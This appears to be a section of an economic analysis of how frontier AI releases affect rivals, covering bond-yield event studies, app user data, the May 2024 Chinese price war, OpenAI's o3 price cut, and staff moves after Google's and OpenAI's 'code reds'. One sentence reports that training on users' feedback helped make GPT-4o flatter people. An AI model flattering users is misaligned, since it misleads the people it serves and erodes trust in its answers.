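Both bond studies assume that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves yields, but companies may time their launches around their rivals or market conditions.

Andrews and Farboodi's main test assigns releases random dates within each year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that one company's release never leads another to hurry its own. The assumption is a problem if companies time their releases against rivals.

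Their list of releases allows a rough check of this assumption. Its 31 launches include 128 pairs in which two different companies launched in the same calendar year. If each launch fell on a random weekday of its year, each pair would have a 1.9% chance of being at most three days apart, which gives about 2.5 such pairs on average. There are six, including GPT-4 and the first Claude, which both launched on 14 March 2023. The probability of six or more by chance is about 4%.

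The apparent evidence of deliberate timing depends on two uncertain dates. Andrews and Farboodi date Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024 and Gemini 2.0 to 30 January 2025, while Björkegren dates them to 28 March 2024 and 11 December 2024. With his dates there are only four close pairs, and at least that many would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The three-day limit is also arbitrary.

Andrews and Farboodi also used a test that allows for any pattern in the release dates. It keeps the calendar of releases fixed and slides the bond data past it by up to 199 trading days in either direction, much like sliding one company's launch calendar past another's. This requires yields to behave in broadly the same way throughout the period, and it needs so much data after the last release that they had to drop every release after 7 July 2025. The corrected probabilities were higher than under the random-date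 test:

| Releases | Window either side | Random dates | Sliding bond data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 trading days | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| All | 30 trading days | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Forecasts moved earlier | 15 trading days | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Forecasts moved earlier | 30 trading days | 4.0% | 12.0% |

The evidence is weaker under the more cautious test, but some of it remains. The smaller sample may explain part of the weakening.

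Companies could bias the results in either direction by timing releases to suit the market. If they launch when investors are optimistic about growth, yields will tend to be rising, which would hide a fall caused by the release. If the optimism comes from expected cuts in interest rates, yields will be falling while technology shares rise, and the release will appear to have lowered yields. In that case, share prices should also be unusually strong around releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly behaved around releases as they did around random dates, so there is little sign that companies launch into rising markets.

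They also checked whether other events could explain the fall in long-term yields around the 17 releases. The fall remained significant when they compared the releases with random selections from the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, economic data reports, government bond auctions and technology conferences. For longer maturities, it also remained significant when they controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, but leaving out their release date, or any other single date, did not change the results much.

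These checks make a single coincidence an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out a slower trend that affects both yields and when models are ready. Björkegren's comparison of open and closed releases is safer in one respect, because timing could explain the result only if it differed between the two groups. It might well differ, since open releases come from a different mix of companies and countries.

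### Customers taken or a bigger market

Even a perfect estimate of how a release moved a rival's share price would be hard to interpret, because the price combines two opposing effects. A new model can lower rivals' value by taking their customers, and it can raise the value of every company that sells AI by interesting more people in it.

Cohen and colleagues tried to separate them using daily user data for seven AI assistants' mobile apps from May 2023 to December 2025. The four researchers work at universities, but the consultancy Charles River Associates published the study. Total daily users rose after each of the 15 launches they studied, by an average of 13.7% in the following 30 days. Rivals also gained users, as ChatGPT did after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude did after OpenAI released o3. Cohen and colleagues conclude that launches expand the market and take few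 customers from competitors.

This is a correlation, as the study acknowledges, and its own figures show that launches can't explain all of the growth. Fifteen increases of 13.7% would multiply the market nearly sevenfold, but it grew by a factor of about 3.6, judging by ChatGPT's user numbers and market share at the start and end of the study. The windows around different launches overlap, so the study counts some of the same growth several times.

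A rival can also lose customers while its total number of users grows. An app that normally grows by 10% a month still gains users if a competitor's launch cuts its growth to 6%. ChatGPT's share of the market fell from 89% to 79% over the study period, while its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. With 89% of the December 2025 market, it would have had about 440 million. But the market might have been smaller without its rivals' launches, and nobody knows by how much.

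The study covers only mobile apps, so it leaves out sales to businesses and developers. OpenRouter's data, which come mostly from developers, show a similar pattern. According to Taboga, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of the service's traffic to 23% between January 2025 and July 2026, while their weekly use rose nearly fortyfold. Investors could reasonably have seen the growth of competing models as good or bad news for those four companies.

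### From a rival's value to its conduct

Knowing whether a rival gained or lost value still wouldn't reveal what it did next.

| Rival's shares | Why it might speed up | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | It has to catch up to keep its customers | Money is harder to raise, and catching up may look hopeless |
| Rise | A bigger market makes a better model worth more | It can earn more without doing anything differently |

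Kimi K3 took away Zhipu's lead among open-weight models, which is a good reason for Zhipu to hurry. But after a 35.1% fall in its share price, Zhipu would have to sell about 54% more shares to raise the same amount of money. A company that depends on investors to pay for computing power might have to cut its research just when it most wants to expand it. A similar fall would constrain Alphabet much less, because it can pay for research from its advertising profits.

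Investors can also be wrong about what companies will do. The fall in Nvidia's shares after R1 implied that AI developers would buy fewer chips than investors had expected. Instead, Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Perhaps it would have been higher without R1, but anyone who predicted from the share price that developers would cut back would have been badly wrong.

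None of these studies measures what a rival did after a release. A researcher could compare each rival's abnormal return with the later change in its research spending, to see whether companies that lose more value then spend more or less. The main obstacle is that companies report their spending only once a quarter. At the 2026 pace of one flagship launch every eight days, about eleven launches fall in each quarter, so a researcher couldn't tell from the spending figures which launch a company was responding to.

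## Price cuts after rival releases

Unlike spending figures, list prices are always public and change on a known day, so a price cut is one of the few responses to a rival that outsiders can date precisely.

Developers buy access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send the model text and receive its answers. Sellers charge per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. To get one number per model, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assumes three input tokens for every output token:

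$$P = \frac{3P_{\text{in}} + P_{\text{out}}}{4}.$$

OpenAI's o3 first cost developers $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a blended price of $17.50 at three input tokens for every output token. Many customers pay less, because large companies negotiate discounts and sellers charge less for requests that can wait. A competitor could therefore respond to a release with private discounts that don't appear in list prices.

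### What a cascade would look like

A price cascade is a run of price cuts by several suppliers, each following another's. Convincing evidence of one would be cuts that come within days of each other, apply to products of similar capability, and are larger than falling costs can explain. The last condition is the hardest to check, because sellers keep their costs private. If $c$ is the cost of serving a million tokens and $m$ is the markup, then $P = mc$, and a cut splits into two parts:

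$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{after}}} = \ln\frac{c_{\text{before}}}{c_{\text{after}}} + \ln\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}}.$$

A rival's release puts pressure on $m$. Better chips and software lower $c$ even without a rival release, and outsiders can see only the resulting price.

One rough check is to compare a cut with the usual pace of decline. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that between April 2024 and November 2025 the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the best-value models. If prices fall by a factor $g$ each year, a cut by a factor $k$ equals $\ln k / \ln g$ years of ordinary decline, so at these rates halving a price equals four or five months of decline.

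Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. They usually offer lower prices on its successor instead. Gundlach and colleagues found only one change to a proprietary model's price in their data, so several large cuts to existing models within two weeks would be very unusual without some shared trigger.

### The Chinese price war of May 2024

DeepSeek released its V2 model on 6 May 2024 at 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was charging 120 yuan per million output tokens for its Wenxin 4.0 model. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* gives dates for most of the price cuts that followed, and Lim's *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024) adds iFlytek's.

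| Date | Company and product | Yuan per million input tokens | Cut | Days since DeepSeek-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek-V2 | 1 (new model) | – | 0 |
| 11 May | Zhipu, GLM-3-Turbo | 5 → 1 | 80% | 5 |
| 15 May | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | 0.8 (first published price) | – | 9 |
| 21 May | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 20 → 0.5 | 97.5% | 15 |
| 21 May, four hours later | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Free | 100% | 15 |
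| 22 May | iFlytek, Spark | 21 | Not reported | 16 |

*Baidu Follows Alibaba's Steep LLM Price Cut* (Chen and Zheng, 2024) cites a statement of 21 May in which Baidu confirmed that it had made the two models free for all business users. The five-day gap before Zhipu's cut also appears in a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, published by MR Online.

Costs could not have fallen nearly as much as prices in that time. Alibaba's cut equals 19 to 27 months of ordinary decline, and two weeks is far too short to retrain a model using DeepSeek's methods. Either Alibaba had been charging much more than its costs or it decided to sell at a loss. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, credited improvements in his company's core technology and said it could join the price war without losing money, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI announces second price cut in a month* (2024).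 That could be true even if DeepSeek prompted the cut, because Zhipu's costs may have fallen months earlier and the company may have kept the savings until a competitor forced it to pass them on.

The products were less comparable. Liang said Zhipu had cut the price of an entry-level product while its flagships stayed expensive. By TechNode's figures, Zhipu's most advanced model still cost 100 yuan per million input tokens in June, a hundred times DeepSeek-V2's price. Baidu made its lighter models free, and iFlytek's new price was 26 times ByteDance's. Liang considered ByteDance the first to really match DeepSeek. The start-up 01.AI refused to cut prices and kept its Yi-Large model at 20 yuan.

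It is also unclear which company started the price war. KrASIA names DeepSeek-V2 as the catalyst, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* says DeepSeek's new architecture had lowered the cost of running models enough to trigger it. Lim begins with ByteDance and never mentions DeepSeek. Alibaba's new price was below both companies' prices, so it doesn't help identify which of them started it.

The price cuts may also have had a common cause. BusinessLIVE's *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* (2024) reported that Alibaba, Tencent and others had already been cutting cloud-computing prices for months, and that many cloud companies used AI to attract customers. They might therefore have cut model prices anyway, but that would not explain why Baidu acted four hours after Alibaba. Baidu's cut is the clearest rival response in the sequence, though Baidu must have prepared it beforehand. All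 these companies except DeepSeek and ByteDance were repricing models they already sold, so the cuts are not evidence that any capability appeared sooner.

### OpenAI's 80% cut to o3

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI cut o3's price from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. In *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, edwinarbus (2025) called it the "Same exact model—just cheaper" and credited improvements to the software that runs it. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI quoted by Willison, said the company had not quantized the model (stored its numbers less precisely to save computing power).

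Others credited Google. Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025) argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro had offered nearly the same performance for a quarter of the price, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, its most powerful reasoning model* (2025) also saw the cut as putting OpenAI in more direct competition with Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Willison listed the prices of several competing models that day:

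| Model | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, old price | $10 | $40 | $17.50 |
| o3, new price | $2 | $8 | $3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shorter prompts | $1.25 | $10 | $3.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | $2 | $8 | $3.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $3 | $15 | $6.00 |
| Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 | $30.00 |

The new blended price is within 2% of Gemini's, which looks like deliberate matching, but it is also the same as the price of OpenAI's own GPT-4.1. If the two OpenAI models take about the same computing power per token, OpenAI may just have stopped charging extra for reasoning.

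The size of the cut doesn't show whether competition caused it either. Prices ordinarily take 8 to 12 months to fall fivefold, and developers had been able to use o3 for only 55 days. If better software halved the cost of running the model, the markup shrank by a factor of 2.5, but if it cut the cost fivefold, the markup didn't change. Even then, competition could explain why OpenAI passed the saving on.

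The Chinese case is clearer because several companies cut prices in quick succession. No similar series of cuts seems to have followed OpenAI's o3 cut. Gundlach and colleagues' data, which run to November 2025, contain only one change to a proprietary model's price, so rivals that wanted to respond to OpenAI probably did so through the prices of new models.

The effective date of the o3 cut also varies by seller. Microsoft applied the new price to customers of its Azure cloud service from 1 June, nine days before OpenAI's announcement, though it may have backdated the change (Microsoft, 2025). One developer on OpenAI's forum complained of paying the old rate almost two hours after the announcement. A cascade test that looks for responses within a few days could easily put such cuts in the wrong order.

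### A statistical break in May 2024

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) studies the whole market and finds that token prices fell about 600-fold from 2020 to 2026. That figure compares OpenAI's GPT-3, at $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 in February 2025. The newer model is far more capable, so the price of a given capability fell even more. But GPT-3 was the best model OpenAI sold, while Flash was one of Google's cheap ones. OpenAI's o1-pro cost $150 per million input tokens, 2.5 times as much as GPT-3.

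Du also finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 ($F = 5.74$, $p = 0.005$) and interprets it as a shift from technology-driven to competition-driven price decline. Du uses a Chow test, which fits separate trend lines to prices before and after a date and tests whether they fit significantly better than a single line.

The test uses 60 price records, 16 from before the break and 44 from after it. Du calculated $F$ for each possible date and chose the date with the highest value, 5.74. A $p$ of 0.005 would be correct if he had fixed the date in advance, but searching for the best date makes a high $F$ much more likely by chance. In the economist Donald Andrews's standard tables, which allow for this search, $F$ must reach about 5.9 for significance at the 5% level and 5.0 at the 10% level. Du's value narrowly misses the 5% threshold, though the tables are only a rough guide for data with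 a trend. The $F$ for July 2024 is almost as high, at 5.29, so the test doesn't clearly identify May as the break date.

The sample is also badly suited to detecting the Chinese price war. Of the 62 records Du collected, 36 are for OpenAI and Anthropic models, only nine are for DeepSeek and Alibaba, and none are for ByteDance, Baidu or Zhipu. Small, cheap models also became more common around this time, and from late 2024 companies began selling expensive reasoning models. This shift in the mix of models can change the slope of a pooled trend line even if no company changes a price. For the most expensive group of models, Du's trend explains only 3% of the variation.

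The technology also changed that month. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for the original GPT-4. Du counts this release among the events that started a competition-driven decline in prices, but OpenAI could hardly have offered GPT-4's performance at that price without a more efficient model. He also lists GPT-4o mini, which came out two months after the break.

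Du's other results suggest that technical advances lowered prices. He attributes essentially all of the reduction in cost to software and architecture, and estimates that the best available ratio of quality to price improved about fourfold during 2024. However, the fourfold estimate uses price as its measure of cost, so a company that gives up its profit margin appears to have become more productive. Neither the break test nor this productivity estimate can distinguish a price war from a technical advance.

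The o3 cut shows how quickly such figures can go out of date. Du calculates that reasoning models cost 23.4 times as much as others in the second quarter of 2025, based on o3's original price of $10. After the cut on 10 June, the ratio was 4.7.

### Separating competition from cheaper production

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate the effect of cheaper production from that of shrinking markups. Rival companies can all sell access to the same open-weight models, so competition should keep the prices of these models close to cost. If so, their price falls mostly reflect cheaper production, and if prices across all models fall faster, the difference reflects shrinking markups. The table gives the yearly factors by which prices fell for the best-value models on two tests.

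| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Of which hardware | Of which software and design | Left for competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| Mathematics (mock AIME) | 11.7 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The last column is the all-model factor divided by the open-weight one. Competition adds little on the science test, but on the mathematics test it contributes more than better hardware does. However, the 90% intervals for mathematics run from 5.3 to 25.9 for all models and from 1.9 to 11.3 for open-weight models, so the data are also consistent with no competition effect.

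Even a fall in production costs can be misleading. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates that the price of a fixed capability fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, but notes that these declines also reflect hardware, pricing decisions and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). Cutting the computing power needed to run a model tenfold can take 10 to 100 times as much computing power in training. Some of the saving on each token is therefore offset by what the company has already spent on training.

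### The price of a token and the price of a task

A lower token price doesn't always make work cheaper, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model through a test became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* gives token prices for six models in July 2026 and, in the right-hand column, the cost of running each one through all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index.

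| Model | Input | Output | Blended | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $20.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $11.25 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $10.00 | $3,753 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | $6.00 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $6 | $3.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $2.15 | $712 |

GPT-5.6 Sol cost more per token than Claude Opus 4.8 but less to run through the tests. Kimi K3 was 47% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol on the blended price but only 29% cheaper in use, because it generated about twice as many output tokens as a typical model. A researcher who looked only at list prices would overestimate how far Moonshot undercut OpenAI.

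Prices for new models don't follow a consistent trend either. Claude Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token as Opus 4, and Opus 4.8 stayed at that price, but Anthropic then charged twice as much for Fable 5. OpenAI charged more than twice as much per token for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.2. So a company with a better model to sell can respond to a rival by raising prices.

Zhu's price index attempts to account for these differences in quality. Following each model's own price from January 2025 to July 2026 gives a fall of only 7% a year. Zhu then estimated each model's capability from 4,605 test scores and used a regression to work out how the price of a given capability changed:

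$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}.$$

Here $p_{et}$ is the price of model $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is its capability, and the monthly change in $\delta_t$ is the price change at constant capability. This index falls by about 40% a year, with an interval of 10% to 59%. Average list prices rose slightly over the period, so the whole fall comes from better models entering at similar prices.

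Zhu's index fell much more slowly than the fivefold to tenfold decline that Gundlach and colleagues found, partly because they tracked only the best-value models while the index covers every model on sale. Zhu's result also depends on which tests are used. Dropping six tests that the models may have seen in training barely changes the ranking of models, but it reduces the fall to 29% a year, with an interval that includes zero.

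February and September 2025 account for half of the index's total fall. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the index in February, with R1 contributing about a third of that month's fall and o3-mini about an eighth. OpenAI priced o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, which is 63% less than its predecessor, o1-mini, and almost exactly twice R1's price. The cut might be a response to R1, but proving it would require knowing what OpenAI planned to charge before R1's release on 20 January.

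From January to July 2026, Zhu's index did not fall, even though companies were launching models faster than ever. If every strong release forced rivals to lower their prices, the index should have fallen fastest in these months. The interval for the seven-month change runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise, so a modest fall is still possible.

The November 2026 version of Zhu's paper withdraws an earlier result on the price of a completed task. The only available token counts came from one measurement in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Depending on the method, the estimates range from a substantial fall to a large rise, and none is statistically significant. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of completing tasks at a given level has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate,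 too few to test it.

### Price cuts as outside shocks

Some researchers use OpenAI's price cuts as natural experiments. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) examines more than 13 million reviews on the website Trustpilot around ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut prices or launched models. It treats these dates as "plausibly exogenous shocks", meaning that nothing on Trustpilot caused them. In the week after these dates, ratings from unverified reviewers fell relative to those from verified ones. New models drove this effect more than price cuts did.

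The assumption is reasonable for that question, because OpenAI presumably doesn't set its prices according to Trustpilot reviews, but it would fail in a study of how rivals respond to OpenAI. Suppose Google launches a strong model, and OpenAI and Anthropic both respond by cutting prices within two weeks. A researcher who treats OpenAI's cut as an outside shock would wrongly conclude that it caused Anthropic's. One of the ten dates, the GPT-4o launch on 13 May 2024, falls between Zhipu's cut and ByteDance's price announcement. A study of Chinese prices that used GPT-4o as its shock could credit OpenAI with part of a price war that had begun a week earlier.

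### Whether cheaper models pay for faster research

Price cuts could speed up development by attracting customers, whose payments fund research, or slow it down by reducing the profit on each sale. A company's gross profit is $(P - c)Q$, where $P$ is the price per token, $c$ is the cost of serving a token, and $Q$ is the number of tokens sold. Suppose a company charges $10 per million tokens, which cost $4 to serve, then halves its price to match a rival. Its revenue recovers if customers use twice as many tokens, but its gross profit recovers only if they use six times as many, because the profit per million tokens has dropped from $6 to $1. If better software also halves the cost, doubling usage is enough to restore gross profit.

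*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, a 68-fold increase. Prices can explain only part of this growth. Zhu's index fell by a little over half during 2025 and then levelled off, so each 1% fall in price would have had to raise usage by about 5% to account for all of it. He, Chen and colleagues attribute much of the growth to agents, which call a model repeatedly to complete a task. OpenRouter's own customer base has also grown.

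A price war affects some companies much more than others. KrASIA noted that big Chinese companies could treat cheap models as a "storefront" for their cloud services, while start-ups had less to fall back on. Le's *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market* also reported pressure on start-ups. DeepSeek was in a comfortable position because it belonged to a hedge fund and, according to Liang, its prices left a modest profit. eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* reported that the V4 model prompted another round of cuts in 2026, and cited doubts about whether Xiaomi could sustain a 99% cut. As with falls in share prices, the companies most likely to cut research are those with no other business to pay for it.

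Price competition also encourages companies to find cheaper ways to run their models, which can directly speed up research. Developers train reasoning models by having them generate huge numbers of answers, so software that makes each answer cheaper also makes training cheaper. If Gemini's low price led OpenAI to improve the software that runs o3, OpenAI's next models probably benefited too. OpenAI credited its engineers with the improvement but did not explain when or why they began the work.

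## Staff reassignment and hiring

A company under pressure from a rival can put more people on its next model in three ways. It can move staff from other teams, hire them from rivals, or hire people who have never worked on frontier models. Press coverage of the "talent war" often runs these together, but they have different effects on the field as a whole. Let $F_i$ be the number of people who develop frontier models at company $i$. Over any period it changes by

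$$\Delta F_i = T_i + N_i + A_i - B_i - X_i .$$

$T_i$ is the number of staff the company moves into this work from its other teams, minus those it moves out. $N_i$ is the number of newcomers it hires, $A_i$ the number of people it hires from rivals, $B_i$ the number it loses to them, and $X_i$ the number who leave the field. One company's hire from a rival is the rival's loss, so $A$ and $B$ cancel across the industry:

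$$\sum_i \Delta F_i = \sum_i (T_i + N_i - X_i).$$

Hiring people new to the field clearly increases the number working on frontier development. Reassignment increases it only if staff move into frontier development from other work. Moving an engineer from advertising to making ChatGPT respond faster changes the product but does not increase that number.

Hiring from a rival doesn't change the field's total headcount, but it can spread knowledge. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that moves by key people have transferred knowledge between frontier companies and contributed to some of the industry's main shifts. Such transfers could help a lagging company catch up, and might advance the frontier if two companies each knew half of a method. The field can also lose some work if researchers have to wait before starting their new jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing noncompete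 clauses that stop some researchers from joining a rival for six to 12 months.

Many people who join frontier companies already have experience in AI. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift of AI researchers to top technology companies between 2005 and 2020. A professor who joins one of these companies adds to $N$, but may publish less research that other companies can use.

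### Google after ChatGPT

About three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Sundar Pichai had "upended" the work of several groups at Google. Google had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop and release AI prototypes and products until a conference in May 2023, according to the passage quoted in ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*.

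Most accounts of this "code red" describe a push for products. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users. Quartz, summarising a Wired article based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees, reported that Google gave its AI team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. If counted from ChatGPT's launch, the 100 days ended on 10 March 2023, the same month Google opened Bard.

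Google already had much of what it needed to compete with ChatGPT. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* reported that consumers had been able to try a limited version of LaMDA, Google's chatbot model, since August 2022. The first months of the code red therefore look more like a shift toward launching products than faster development. The reassignments may even have slowed research and safety work, because some of the staff came from those departments. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its risk assessments. At Meta, employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products, which would have sped up launches without reassigning staff.

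Google's merger of DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, later in 2023 is a better candidate for a speed-up. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, write that Demis Hassabis, who ran the merged lab, redoubled its work on language models. By December 2023 the first Gemini model matched ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The merger may well have brought that date forward by ending duplicate work, although combining two large labs also takes time. But Google was catching up with OpenAI, so an earlier Gemini would not by itself have advanced the frontier.

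### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman's memo of 1 December 2025 called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and announced daily calls for the people responsible for improving the chatbot. It adds that he postponed advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse, and that OpenAI had already declared a milder "code orange".

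Altman asked mostly for refinements to ChatGPT: more personalisation, faster and more reliable answers, and a wider range of questions it would answer. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that he also wanted "better use of user signals", meaning more training on users' one-click feedback. This changes how OpenAI trains its models, but the gain that impressed managers was in daily users. Earlier reliance on such feedback had helped make the GPT-4o model flatter people.

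Some of the work probably did go into the models' abilities. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said the code red was about the rate of improvement "in focus areas within the models", according to Fortune (2025). Fidji Simo said the code red had helped with the release of GPT-5.2 and brought more resources to ChatGPT "in general".

No report gives the number of people who moved. OpenAI had 3,200 employees and planned to end the code red after eight weeks, according to Kahn and colleagues. If a tenth of them had switched to frontier development for the whole period, the gain would have been

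$$320 \times \frac{8}{52} \approx 49 \text{ person-years},$$

or about 1.5% of the company's work in a year. The real gain was probably smaller, because the eight weeks included the winter holidays and people need time to learn unfamiliar work. It came too late to explain GPT-5.2's abilities, because outside testers already had the model.

Even without Gemini 3, OpenAI might have declared a code red over something else. It had done so over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, and Windows Central quotes Altman as saying these episodes usually last six or eight weeks. Managers were reacting to a threat they expected, and ten days after the memo Altman said Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's metrics less than the company had feared, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push*.

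A slower change at OpenAI may have mattered more than the eight weeks. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times report, cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers apply to executives for computing "credits", and those who worked on other kinds of model often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power. Both claims could be true if Chen counts research on language models as foundational.

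Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning after training, and people close to him said OpenAI's leaders had refused him more computing power and staff. If OpenAI moves resources from projects like his to its next language model, that model may arrive sooner, but the results of the experimental work may come later or from somewhere else. So the net effect on AI development could be positive or negative.

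Gemini 3 was probably not the only cause of this shift. One person told the Financial Times that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year, so the shift may have begun before Gemini 3. Altman's memo paused the video generator Sora for eight weeks, and OpenAI later decided to shut it down. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* attributes the closure to a move to more profitable investments, so Sora's staff might have moved in 2026 anyway.

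The two code reds are strong evidence that managers at Google and OpenAI felt threatened and changed what people worked on. Nobody outside the companies has measured whether either did more research as a result.

### What the data miss

Researchers mostly study job changes using online professional profiles. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. The database runs to 2024, but the study stops at 2022 because coverage of job changes gets worse after that. Its data therefore end around the time ChatGPT came out.

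They also kept only moves between publicly listed companies, so a researcher who left Google for OpenAI doesn't appear in their network. To find AI jobs, they searched titles and descriptions for 213 terms, and counted jobs with no usable text as unrelated to AI. Frontier companies call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", which their search would miss unless the person had written a description.

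Job postings have an exact date and appear closer to when managers decide to hire. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) uses the number of new postings per company each month, from the data company Lightcast. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) points out that postings are only a proxy for demand, because one posting may lead to several hires or none. Companies probably don't advertise for the few researchers they want most.

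Outsiders can also misread a posting. PPC Land treated OpenAI's September 2025 search for a "Growth Paid Marketing Platform Engineer" as a step towards selling advertisements in ChatGPT. The job involved managing campaigns and connecting to large advertising platforms, which seems to fit buying advertisements at least as well as selling them. The posting stayed the same when Altman delayed the advertising plans 68 days later.

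Total headcount can be a misleading measure of how a company responds to a competitor's release. Google announced 12,000 layoffs in January 2023, during its code red, so its headcount was falling while it moved more people into AI products.

Author lists on research papers can reveal some moves inside a company, which none of the other sources do well. DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, named 29 authors. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 have since left, and cites a Financial Times finding that DeepMind had reassigned most of the 29 within a year, some to Gemini projects. This method works only while companies publish, and DeepMind has introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers to keep rivals from benefiting.

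### Who moved where

The most detailed recent figures on frontier companies come from Zeki Data, a British data company, and Nolan had exclusive access to them. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22.

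These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. If its headcount grows by a share $g$ in a year and a share $d$ of its staff leave, it must hire a share $g + d$, so the ratio of hires to leavers is $1 + g/d$. The last column of the table shows the ratio each company would have if it lost 15% of its staff each year, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Company | Yearly headcount growth | Reported ratio | Ratio if 15% left each year |
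|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 11 |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| DeepMind | 27% | About 2 | 2.8 |

Growth alone would put the three companies in the same order, but loyalty probably explains some of the remaining difference between them. *Anthropic sets the pace in the talent race*, a 2025 analysis, found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

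DeepMind may have gained specialists in language and multimodal models (which also handle images or sound), despite Zeki's claim that it is losing ground in language models. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left over 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. At two hires per leaver, 100 departures would include about 19 specialists and the 200 arrivals about 31, so their number would have grown even though their share of DeepMind's staff fell.

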